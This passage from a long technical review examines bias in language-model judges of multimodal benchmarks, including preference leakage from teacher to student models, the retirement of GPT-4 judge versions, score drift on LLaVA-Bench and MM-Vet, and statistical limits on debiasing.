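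A study can also be too small to detect a real effect. Żatuchin estimates that the combined data had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. Llama's lift in the four-family study was also 3.4 points. Adding models would help more than collecting more judgments. With five models, 3,000 judgments for each pairing of judge and writer would give an 85% chance of detecting a 5-point preference in a single dataset, while eight models would need only 200 judgments per pairing to reach 86%.

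The choice of models probably matters most. In the medical study alone, rank bias varied from 0.32 to 2.94 positions, and removing the Qwen judge from the four-family panel cut the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points. An average over one set of judges is therefore a poor guide to another set. Anyone who wants to use a particular judge should test it on answers similar to those it will grade.

A varied panel is a reasonable precaution against preferences specific to one model or family, but it does not protect against preferences that all its members share. Averaging the choices of the five models in Żatuchin's data would still rank GPT-4's product descriptions far above the human-written ones, although most people chose the human-written ones.

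## Experiments in which the teacher and the judge are related

Koyama and colleagues could not tell whether shared training data explains why LLaVA-1.5, when used as a judge, favours its successors. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how training data affects judges' verdicts by training identical text models on data from different teachers. The study, which introduced the term "preference leakage", appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. It isolates the overlap found in LLaVA, where GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the result.

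### Three teachers that also judge

Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts, drawn at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. For each of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, they then trained three identical copies, one on each teacher's answers, so the three students differed only in their teacher. They used the versions without instruction tuning, because that tuning might already have included answers from some other model.

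The students answered the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that reduces the influence of answer length. Li and colleagues paired the students, and all three teachers judged which answer in each pair was better. No judge graded its own answers, because every answer came from a student trained on that judge's output or another teacher's.

### The preference leakage score

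Suppose student A learned from teacher A and student B from teacher B, and both teachers judge the two students against each other. A student's average is the mean of the win rates it gets from the two judges. The preference leakage score measures how far each student's own teacher lifts it above that average:

score = ½ × [(A's win rate from judge A − A's average) / A's average + (B's win rate from judge B − B's average) / B's average]

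Here is an example with invented win rates:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Average | Lift from its own teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 7.5 / 52.5 = 14.3% |
| Student B | 40% | 55% | 47.5% | 7.5 / 47.5 = 15.8% |

The score is the mean of the two lifts, about 15%. Both judges rate the same answers, so a quality difference that they both detect doesn't produce a positive score.

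In one real comparison, on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of cases, but Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%, so the winner would have depended on which judge a developer chose. The score for this pair is 18.4%.

When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the judges' win rates in percentage points, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3. If the true win rate is halfway between the judges' figures, each judge inflates its student's win rate by about 9 points, half the score. The score can also exaggerate the gap when the students are unequal. If one judge gave student A a 95% win rate and the other gave it 85%, the gap would be 10 points but the score would be 28%.

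The score doesn't show which of the two judges is biased and, like other crossed comparisons, it misses any preference they share.

### How large the effect was

The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks. The last three rows come from a later addition to the study, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
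| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Claude and GPT-4o | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude and Llama | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The effect is large for some pairs and absent for others. Every pair with Gemini has a high score, which suggests that Gemini accounts for much of the effect. Adding the two judges' biases together doesn't explain all the scores. It would fit the first three rows if the bias were 20 to 24 points for Gemini, about 4 for GPT-4o and slightly below zero for Llama, but it doesn't fit the Claude rows. With the Mistral students, Claude's bias would have to be about +7 when paired with GPT-4o and −8 when paired with Gemini. The overlap between two judges' preferences probably matters too. GPT-4o and Llama may score near zero as a pair because they prefer similar answers, rather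 than because both are unbiased.

Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, and took the majority choice. Compared with those choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o second most and Llama least. LLaVA's teacher and judge both came from the GPT family, so GPT-4o's middle ranking is probably a better guide to its case than the headline figure of 23.6%.

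The results for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair are reliable. Over three repeated runs with the Mistral students, scores typically varied by a point or less. Li and colleagues also resampled the Arena-Hard questions 10,000 times and found that chance alone was very unlikely to explain this pair's score with either base model. In Chinese, with Qwen-3-8B as the student, the average was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

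The exact size of the effect is less certain. When the researchers reworded the judges' instructions, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 18.4% to 16.5%. For Llama and Gemini with the Mistral students, the main results give 13.1% on Arena-Hard but the resampling analysis gives 7.4%.

### How closely teacher and judge are related

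In the main experiment, each student's teacher and judge were the same model. Li and colleagues then tested more distantly related teachers and judges, using Mistral-7B students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
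| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's output wrote the training answers for another Mistral model, which GPT-4o then judged. The Gemini experiments used the same setup. The extra step hardly reduced the leakage, even when the intermediate model answered prompts it had not trained on. VLM datasets often involve such a step. For example, ShareGPT4V's captioning model learned from GPT-4V and then wrote captions for training other models. A student could therefore pick up GPT-4V's habits without training directly on its output.

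For the family rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were again the teachers. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged in one test, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged in the other. Li and colleagues attribute the older judges' lower score, 2.8%, to differences in architecture and training data. It may also be lower because the older models are weaker judges. Two judges that chose at random would each give every student 50%, which would produce a score of zero. The 2.8% may therefore partly reflect noisy verdicts, and it isn't strong evidence that an older model from the teacher's family is a safe judge.

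### The share of synthetic data and the method of training

Developers often mix one teacher's answers with other data. Li and colleagues simulated this with training sets of 30,000 examples, taking 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the teacher and the rest either from people or from a variety of other models. Leakage rose with the teacher's share in both mixtures, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Diluting the data therefore reduces leakage, but even a small share from the judge's own model can still cause some.

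Smaller students tended to show more leakage. In the Llama 3 series, the average score was 26.8% for the 1B student, 24.5% for the 3B and 23.4% for the 8B. The pattern is less regular for Qwen-2.5, where the 3B student scored highest (35.4%), above the 0.5B (31.1%) and the 14B (27.9%). Li and colleagues suggest that small models can learn little from the training answers beyond features that recur constantly, such as their format. This would fit the earlier finding that models trained by imitation pick up style more easily than knowledge. But the differences are modest, and even the largest students scored above 20%.

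The method of training made a much larger difference:

| How the student learned from the teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on its answers | 23.6% |
| Preference training on its choices | 5.2% |
| Four of its answers as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

LLaVA learned from GPT-4's answers through supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, the student first learned from answers written by people. The teacher then chose between two existing answers to each prompt, and training made the chosen one more probable. The score may have been so much lower because the student never had to imitate the teacher's own text. The human-written answers may also have lowered it by giving both students a common style before the teachers chose any answers.

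### What passes from teacher to student

A judge might favour its students, the models trained on its output, because it recognises their answers. To test this, Li and colleagues asked each judge to identify answers from its own student. With one answer at a time, the judges were right between 41.0% and 53.2% of the time. With two answers side by side, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Llama's result is low enough to suggest that it could tell the students' answers apart but misidentified which were its own student's. None of the judges could reliably identify its own student, so explicit recognition is unlikely to explain their bias towards their students.

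The students' answers contain traces of the teacher. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify which of the three students generated each answer. It was right for 82.4% of new answers, compared with 33% for guessing. A judge could respond to the same traces without being able to identify their source.

*Style over Substance* (2026) describes a related task, in which a judge chooses the better of two descriptions of a person's emotions in a recording with audio and video. A simple word-frequency classifier could tell which of seven systems had written a description 99.5% of the time. Predicting the preferred description from the names of the two systems alone scored 65.5 out of 100, nearly as high as a judge trained on the recordings and descriptions, which scored 66.8. A judge could therefore do well on that test by responding to a system's style, without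 checking the descriptions against the recording. But some of the systems may be better than others, so relying on the source isn't always a mistake.

To find out which traces matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers before they were judged. Each rewrite was meant to remove one kind of feature while preserving the meaning. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, so Gemini 2.0 replaced it as judge.

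| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and cut it by about a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. This is good evidence that judges respond to surface features their students have learned. Li and colleagues conclude that wording matters much less. That is true for the Llama and Gemini pair, but for GPT-4o and Gemini, changing the wording lowered the score by 6.3 points, compared with 8.5 for removing the style. Much of the reduction may therefore come from passing both students' answers through the same third model, which makes them more alike whatever the instruction.

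A good deal of leakage also remained after each kind of rewriting. Work on self-preference suggests that removing all three features together might not have eliminated it. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms made judges favour their own answers less, but the preference came back when they neutralised style more completely. They explain that judges can also recognise and prefer their own output by its meaning. A student may likewise learn to recommend the same approach to a problem as its teacher, and changing the style of its answers would not hide that.

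The differences between question types fit this account. Leakage was lowest for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and higher for programming and writing, where a question can have several good answers.

### Attempts to remove the bias from the judge

For their tests of remedies, Li and colleagues used existing comparisons with human verdicts. GPT-4 was the judge, and the pairs included answers from models they treat as its students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They measured error bias:

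error bias = share of the other answers' rightful wins that the judge gave to the related answer − share of the related answers' rightful wins that the judge gave to the other

An answer wins rightfully here if people preferred it. Suppose people preferred the unrelated answer in 100 pairs and the related answer in another 100. If the judge got 30 of the first group wrong and 12 of the second, the error bias is 30 − 12 = 18. A judge can make many mistakes and still have an error bias of zero if it makes them equally often in both groups.

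| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Correction based on similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Warning the judge did not reduce its bias towards a student, which makes sense if the judge can't detect that bias. Paraphrasing did not reduce it either, although rewriting had reduced leakage in the other experiment.

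Only the last method, contextual calibration, made a large difference. It estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusts new verdicts to compensate. Applying a single correction to all comparisons made matters slightly worse, perhaps because the bias varies from one kind of question to another. To use contextual calibration, a developer needs a suitable set of comparisons and has to know which models are related to the judge. These relationships are often hard to establish because many developers don't disclose their training data.

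Error bias also has causes other than leakage. If GPT-4 overvalues detail in anyone's writing, and Vicuna's answers are more detailed than a rival's, the measure will include that effect too. Vicuna was also trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and Alpaca on those of text-davinci-003, so their teachers were models related to GPT-4, not GPT-4 itself.

### A small test on real leaderboards

Li and colleagues also used Vicuna when they tried to detect leakage in practice. They compared how three sizes of Vicuna ranked among 41 models that appear on both AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 is the judge, and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. On average, the Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher with the GPT-4 judge than with human voters. The judge ranked its own answers 1.00 place higher than people did.

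Li and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial impact, but it is very weak evidence. The three Vicuna models gained four places in total, and the self-preference figure comes from a single model. It is unclear whether a shift of about one place is unusual without knowing how far unrelated models typically move between the two lists. The lists also use different questions. The researchers explain that few developers document the teacher models they used, which limits how many models such a comparison can include.

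### Replications and related tests

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have reported a direct replication of this study, whether successful or failed, and no one appears to have repeated it with VLMs. The main results therefore rest on one team's experiments with text-only student models.

The closest independent test found no clear sign that a judge gives extra credit to models trained on a related model's data. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training data, in sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples. Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, then scored each model's answers to 200 new scenarios on seven criteria. If Claude gives extra credit to models trained on Claude's data, its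 scores should rise relative to GPT's as the training set grows, for both Granite and Qwen.

For correctness, the gap between Claude's scores and GPT's grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student, as predicted, but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Across the seven criteria and two students, nine of the 14 changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, three in the predicted direction and six in the opposite one. No criterion showed the predicted change for both students.

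This result is evidence against a strong, general effect, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Claude wrote all of the training data, even in the smallest set. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach Claude's style, leakage would be present at every size, and comparing sizes would not reveal it. Li and colleagues instead varied the teacher's share of the data, and could also compare students of different teachers. The teacher and judge in the dental study were different versions of Claude, and Li and colleagues found weaker leakage when the two models were related in this way. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an imperfect control, because its scores differed markedly from those of the other judges on several criteria.

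There is also evidence of the same link in reverse, where the judge is the student. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that small judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts rank GPT-4's own answers too highly. The bias remained when the training data included only verdicts on which GPT-4 and another teacher agreed, so some of it must come from GPT-4's written explanations. These judges stressed features typical of GPT-4's answers, such as a lot of information and many citations. Prometheus-Vision and LLaVA-Critic may have the same bias, since they also learned from GPT models' verdicts.

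Other researchers have responded by separating the models involved. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to supply the training signal and another to evaluate the result, though the researchers acknowledge that this can't remove overlap between the judges' own pretraining data. *CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge from the company that made the model under test. This prevents a judge from grading its own family, but it would still allow GPT-4o to judge a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers, which is the situation in which Li and colleagues found leakage. To prevent that, the rule would also have to take into account which model taught the student.

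### When the answer has to match an image

LLaVA's design resembles the conditions in which preference leakage was strongest. GPT-4 was both teacher and judge and wrote all the image instructions, the training was supervised fine-tuning, and most of the test questions were open-ended. But the preference leakage score of 23.6% can't be used to correct LLaVA's 85.1%, because the leakage score compares students of two teachers by win rate, while LLaVA's score compares a student with its teacher by marks out of 10.

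Images could make leakage weaker or stronger. They could weaken it because an answer about a picture contains claims that are true or false, such as how many suitcases there are. That makes it more like an answer to a mathematics problem than a piece of writing, and leakage was lowest for mathematics. A judge that checked every claim would have less room to reward a familiar style.

But Zou and colleagues found that judges often don't check. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) altered the questions, images and answers given to 26 VLM judges, and found that many of the judges failed to account for important evidence. When a judge makes little use of the image, the style of the answer can count for more, and GPT-4 graded LLaVA without seeing any images.

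A teacher that sees the image can also pass on its misreadings. Gemini gave full marks to its own caption about beehives that weren't there, and it might also fail to penalize the same mistake by a student it had taught. An unrelated judge would be more likely to detect the error. Rewriting an answer's style wouldn't remove this kind of leakage, because it is in the content. Similarly, text-only GPT-4 could pass on its assumptions about typical scenes and later rate them as plausible in LLaVA's answers.

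*CapArena* (2025) compared judges' verdicts on detailed image captions with people's choices, which gives some idea of the combined size of such biases. GPT-4o's estimate of how often each model wins was off by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for METEOR, an older measure based on matching words. Any leakage towards GPT-4o's students would be part of that 4.4. The result is reassuring about the typical model, but the average could hide a larger error for a few models related to the judge, and the comparison did not group models by teacher.

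The experiment by Li and colleagues could be repeated with VLMs. Two teachers would answer the same questions about the same images, two identical VLMs would each learn from one teacher's answers, and both teachers would judge both students. People would need to check the students' claims against the images. If a teacher favoured its own student even where both students' claims were accurate, the likely cause would be style or emphasis. If it mostly overlooked false claims by its student that the other teacher caught, the more likely cause would be that the teacher and student misread the images in the same way.

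## What happened to GPT-4-judged benchmarks in use

An experiment like this would have to use newer judges, because OpenAI has shut down the version of GPT-4 that LLaVA's grading script calls. The remaining evidence from more than three years of GPT-4 grading is a large number of published scores and the notes of people who ran the benchmarks. Nobody controlled the conditions, so it is easier to tell from these records that scores changed than why they changed.

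### How MM-Vet uses GPT-4

Several of the training experiments used the MM-Vet benchmark alongside LLaVA-Bench. For *MM-Vet*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 200 images and wrote or gathered 218 questions, most of which require a combination of skills such as reading text, locating objects and doing arithmetic. GPT-4 receives the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, but not the image, and gives a score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The total is the average score times 100.

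The prompt contains seven graded examples. If an equation has the solutions −1 and −5, an answer with only one of them gets 0.5. For a meme about the misleading names of Iceland and Greenland, an answer that only points out that the names are misleading gets 0.4, and one that also explains the joke gets 1.0. Unlike the scale on LLaVA-Bench, this one does not depend on GPT-4's own answers.

To check GPT-4's grading, the researchers scored 138 answers by hand. GPT-4's scores were close to theirs, differing by 0.042 on average, compared with 0.137 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 0.273 for simple keyword matching. But all 138 answers came from a system built on GPT-4, so the check does not show whether GPT-4 grades other models' answers as accurately. The average also ignores the direction of the errors. An error of 0.042 would add 4.2 points to a model's total if GPT-4 were always too generous,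 but nothing if its errors cancelled out.

GPT-4's scores varied slightly even at temperature 0, so Yu and colleagues graded every model on MM-Vet five times and published the average. They reported a spread of 0.1 to 0.6 points. *MM-Vet v2* (2024) kept the five rounds of grading.

### A score that fell while the answers stayed the same

jh-parking, in *Score change*, a post on the page of MM-Vet's online grader, reported that the grader had begun to give lower scores. A few weeks earlier, the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B had received the published score of 31.1. The same file of answers now received about 28.3. The user then tried the answers that MM-Vet's developers supply for an older 13B LLaVA model.

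| Answers graded | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.1 | about 28.3 |
| LLaVA-13B with Llama 2 | 32.9 | 29.4 |

A maintainer replied that the grader used a copy of gpt-4-0613 hosted on Microsoft's Azure service, which seemed to have had problems recently. They suggested calling OpenAI's own copy or using gpt-4-turbo instead.

This is one user's report, and the maintainer's explanation is a guess. But the answers had not changed, and both files lost about three points, far more than the spread between repeated rounds, so the cause must lie in the grading. Running the judge five times would not have revealed the problem, since all five rounds would have used the same faulty copy. A three-point shift is large compared with the 4.1 points that the 7B model gained on MM-Vet when Wang and colleagues replaced LLaVA's conversations with GPT-4V's. Someone who compared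 the 13B model's new score of 29.4 with the 7B model's published 31.1 would also have wrongly ranked the 7B model higher.

gpt-4-0613 is a snapshot, a dated version of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page explains that developers can use snapshots "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". The post suggests that the name of a snapshot isn't always enough to identify a judge, and that researchers should also record who hosted it and when they used it.

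Newer models have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had weakened their understanding of images, without changing the models' names. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, doesn't let developers set the temperature, so they can't minimize the randomness of its verdicts as MM-Vet's developers did with GPT-4.

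### One benchmark in different toolkits

Many researchers run benchmarks through a toolkit that handles the questions, answers and grading, commonly LMMs-Eval or VLMEvalKit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *LMMs-Eval* that scores from different sources "are not directly comparable", because developers prepare data and process answers differently. Their LLaVA-Bench scores are an example of this.

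| Model | In the experiment by Wang and colleagues | In LMMs-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.4 | 59.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.7 | 66.1 |

The gap is about four points for both models. A different version of the judge could explain it, but so could different settings for generating the answers. Isolating the judge's effect would require scoring the same saved answers with two versions of the judge, much as jh-parking did by accident.

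The GPT-4 versions differ. LLaVA's script specifies gpt-4-0314, MM-Vet's developers chose gpt-4-0613, and the maintainer who answered jh-parking described VLMEvalKit as using gpt-4-turbo. VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart* guide also has instructions for replacing OpenAI's model with a local judge, and the example it uses has only 1.8 billion parameters. Two groups could therefore report MM-Vet scores from VLMEvalKit that came from very different judges. The toolkit puts the judge's name in the file of graded answers, so a reader with access to that file can check. EvalScope, a third toolkit, can run VLMEvalKit's code or its own, and its documentation includes an instruction not to mix the two within a study because their judging logic differs.

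### Which judges are gone

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched them off, and OpenAI has since removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The table shows the status as of December 5, 2026. The date for GPT-4V comes from a developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

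| Judge | Example of its use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V preview | *MLLM-as-a-Judge* | Shut down December 6, 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | LLaVA-Bench | Shut down March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | MM-Vet | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo | VLMEvalKit | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5 mini | The Korean benchmark by Choi and colleagues | Shuts down December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | The bias tests by Zou and colleagues | Partly shut down, the rest to follow on January 14, 2027 |

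Whether GPT-4o is still available depends on the version and the host. OpenAI (2026) removed it from ChatGPT in February but left it available to developers. OpenAI withdrew the May 2024 snapshot in October, but the August and November 2024 snapshots still work. On Azure, Microsoft Learn gives March 31, 2026 as the retirement date for standard deployments of the May and August snapshots, and October 1 for other deployment types. A lab using Azure could therefore have lost access to its GPT-4o judge months before one using OpenAI directly.

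Judge models may also be staying available for less time. gpt-4-0314 was available for about three years. GPT-5 mini will have been available for 16 months when it is retired, according to the volunteer-maintained list endoflife.date. OpenAI recommends a replacement for each model it retires, but Batista points out that the replacement may behave differently. The replacement can still grade answers, but its scores won't be comparable to the old model's.

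### What saved answers still allow

Without the old judge models, nobody can rerun the tests that gave LLaVA its scores of 85.1% and 67.3%, or grade a new model in exactly the same way. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but few academic groups are likely to pay for that to check an old score.

If the researchers kept the models' answers, a new judge or a group of people can still grade them. Regrading would not reproduce the old score, but it could show whether one model still leads another under a different judge. People could also check the answers for invented details that the old judge rewarded.

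Saved GPT-4 scores for every answer also let researchers recompute the total, look for replies that the script failed to parse, and check whether a few questions account for most of a model's lead. They could estimate the retired judge's bias by comparing its scores with new human ratings of the same answers. But the saved scores can't show how GPT-4 would have judged shorter answers or the same answers in the opposite order, because testing that requires running the same judge again.

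Both toolkits save this material, and Zhang and colleagues log each model's answers and a breakdown of its scores. Older work is less well preserved. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum asked whether anyone had archived outputs and benchmark data from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but nobody had replied by mid-November.

### Scores near the top of LLaVA-Bench

LLaVA scored 67.3 on LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) in 2023. A year later, the best models in LMMs-Eval scored above 90. The table compares their scores with how they did on two tests with fixed answers, MathVista (mathematics with images) and MMMU.

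| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.6 | 26.7 | 35.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 88.8 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 90.4 | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 90.7 | 63.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 93.5 | 67.5 | 56.8 |

The models clearly improved, since their scores rose on all three tests, but LLaVA-Bench separates the highest-scoring ones poorly. Between LLaVA-NeXT-34B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B, the score rose by 21.5 points on MathVista and 10.1 on MMMU, but by only 4.7 on LLaVA-Bench. This may be because the newer models improved more at mathematics than at conversation. In any case, small differences on LLaVA-Bench mean very little, because it has only 60 questions. If the reference answers average 8.5 out of 10, they total 510, and one extra mark on a single answer raises a model's relative score by 0.2 points. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and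 a version trained only on single images, which scored 93.7, differ by the same amount.

A relative score can exceed 100, but answers are marked out of 10, so the maximum is about 118 if the reference answers average 8.5. The problem in practice is that good answers cluster at 8 or 9. The reference answers also come from a 2023 text model, so matching them with a score near 100 is no longer a demanding standard.

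A model that scores higher on a GPT-4-judged benchmark doesn't always score higher on other benchmarks. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B scored 74.2 on LLaVA-Bench, while LLaVA-1.5-13B, which is 26 times larger, scored 66.1. On MMMU, the larger model scored higher, 34.8 to 31.4. The smaller model was far better at reading documents, so its lead on LLaVA-Bench may be partly deserved. It may also have learned to write the kind of answer that GPT-4 rates highly.

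### Why GPT-4V scored so well

GPT-4V also scored above 90, well ahead of the models that the developers of RLAIF-V compared with it. RLAIF-V is a method of training VLMs on other models' feedback. A user, Yhyu13, in *Why is GPT4V exceeding high on LLaVA bench?*, asked them about the gap, and one of the developers offered four possible reasons:

1. GPT-4V wrote longer answers. They averaged 181 words, compared with 124 for MiniGemini-34B and 110 for RLAIF-V-7B.
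2. Its answers were better organised, because it had inherited GPT-4's skill at writing.
3. GPT-4, the judge, prefers text in its own style.
4. GPT-4 prefers long answers, perhaps partly because its own are long.

The developer presented these as guesses. All four are plausible, and the tests of judges described earlier support the ones about length and style. The list leaves out the possibility that GPT-4V was better at recognizing what was in the pictures.

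GPT-4V's lead over the early LLaVA models was probably due in large part to accuracy, and MM-Vet provides some evidence for this. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4V to answer briefly, and it still scored 67.7, compared with 32.9 for the best LLaVA model they tested. On questions that required only recognition, GPT-4V scored 89.2 and LLaVA 59.5. GPT-4 judged these answers too, but it compared them with correct ones, so a long or elegant answer would have had less of an advantage. These results don't settle how much of GPT-4V's lead over later models such as RLAIF-V-7B was due to accuracy.

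The LLaVA-Bench scores can't settle it either. One could write the gap between two models as a sum:

gap = effect of accuracy + effect of length + effect of organisation + effect of GPT-4's style

The scores give only the total on the left. GPT-4V differs from RLAIF-V-7B in all four respects, so many combinations of values on the right would fit. Looking at more models would help only a little, because models that see better often also write longer and better organised answers. Separating the effects would require varying one feature at a time, for example by having GPT-4V answer in 110 words, or by giving the same answers to a judge from another company. Even the test with shorter answers would need care, because they may also contain fewer correct facts.

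### What evaluators use in 2026

General comparisons of VLMs now rely mostly on benchmarks with fixed answers. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024, with updates into 2026) describes a toolkit with more than 335 benchmarks and a main leaderboard based on eight. Seven of the eight have fixed answers, and the other is MM-Vet. The paper still describes GPT-4 as the judge for both MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, but anyone who runs either one now has to choose a different judge, so the new scores won't be strictly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

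The leaderboard's results up to September 2025 also show how differently MM-Vet can rank models.

| Model | MMMU | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 77.6 |
| SenseNova-V6.5-Pro | 77.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7 | 83.3 |
| BlueLM-2.6-3B | 62.4 | 78.5 |

GPT-5 had the highest MMMU score of the ten leading models, but on MM-Vet it came ninth, just behind a model with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-5 mini came last. The GPT-4 judge may still have favoured models from its own family, since GPT-5 might have scored even lower with another judge, but any such bias was too small to lift these two above their competitors.

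Even tests with fixed answers often involve a language model, because VLMs don't always reply with a plain "B". VLMEvalKit first looks for an exact match and, if that fails, can ask a model such as ChatGPT which option the reply means. Matching a reply to an option is a much narrower task than judging quality, so the reply's style is less likely to affect the result. The toolkit can also repeat a multiple-choice question with the options rotated through every position, and give credit only if the VLM is right each time. With four options, a model that guesses at random would pass about 0.4% of the time instead of 25%.

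A model that has seen a benchmark in training can score higher on it, even if the benchmark has fixed answers. Zhang and colleagues searched LLaVA's training data and found images that also appear in benchmarks, including MM-Vet, as well as questions with the same structure. Rising scores on an old public benchmark may therefore partly reflect familiarity with it, however the answers are graded. Zhang and colleagues proposed a test that keeps drawing new questions from news sites and forums.

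For open-ended answers, researchers have mostly moved to newer judges with more specific instructions, as Choi and colleagues did with their checklists. They measured how well their judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human ratings, and any model that replaces it will need its own comparison. Other researchers combine questions that have fixed answers with human votes, as Clark and colleagues did for Molmo2.

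## What statistics can recover from a biased judge

The published LLaVA-Bench scores do not distinguish GPT-4V's accuracy from the length and style of its answers. More scores from the same judge would not help, but a sample of human ratings can. Statisticians have worked out how to combine such a sample with a judge's scores, and how much this reduces the number of human ratings needed.

### How a shared style can reverse a ranking

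Suppose GPT-4 rates answers only on quality. It gives its own three reference answers 9, 8 and 10, a student trained on its answers 23 points in total, and a rival trained on other data 24. Now suppose it adds half a point to any answer in its own style, up to the maximum of 10. Only the reference answers and the student's answers get the bonus.

| | Total on quality alone | Relative score | Total with the bonus | Relative score |
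|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 27 | 100% | 28 | 100% |
| Student | 23 | 85.2% | 24.5 | 87.5% |
| Rival | 24 | 88.9% | 24 | 85.7% |

The student now leads, although the answers are the same. Dividing by a common reference can't undo this, because dividing both totals by the same number doesn't change their order. Division would cancel an error that multiplied every score by the same factor, such as a judge that marks everything 5% too high, but not a bonus that only one candidate receives.

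Asking more questions doesn't help either. The judge's average score has three parts:

average score = true quality + bias + random error

The random error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this error is typically about 0.16 points with 90 questions and 0.016 with 9,000, but the judge's half-point bonus stays the same.

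Pairwise comparisons have the same problem, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved. They start from a standard formula for the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

log-odds = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (style of A − style of B) + position effect

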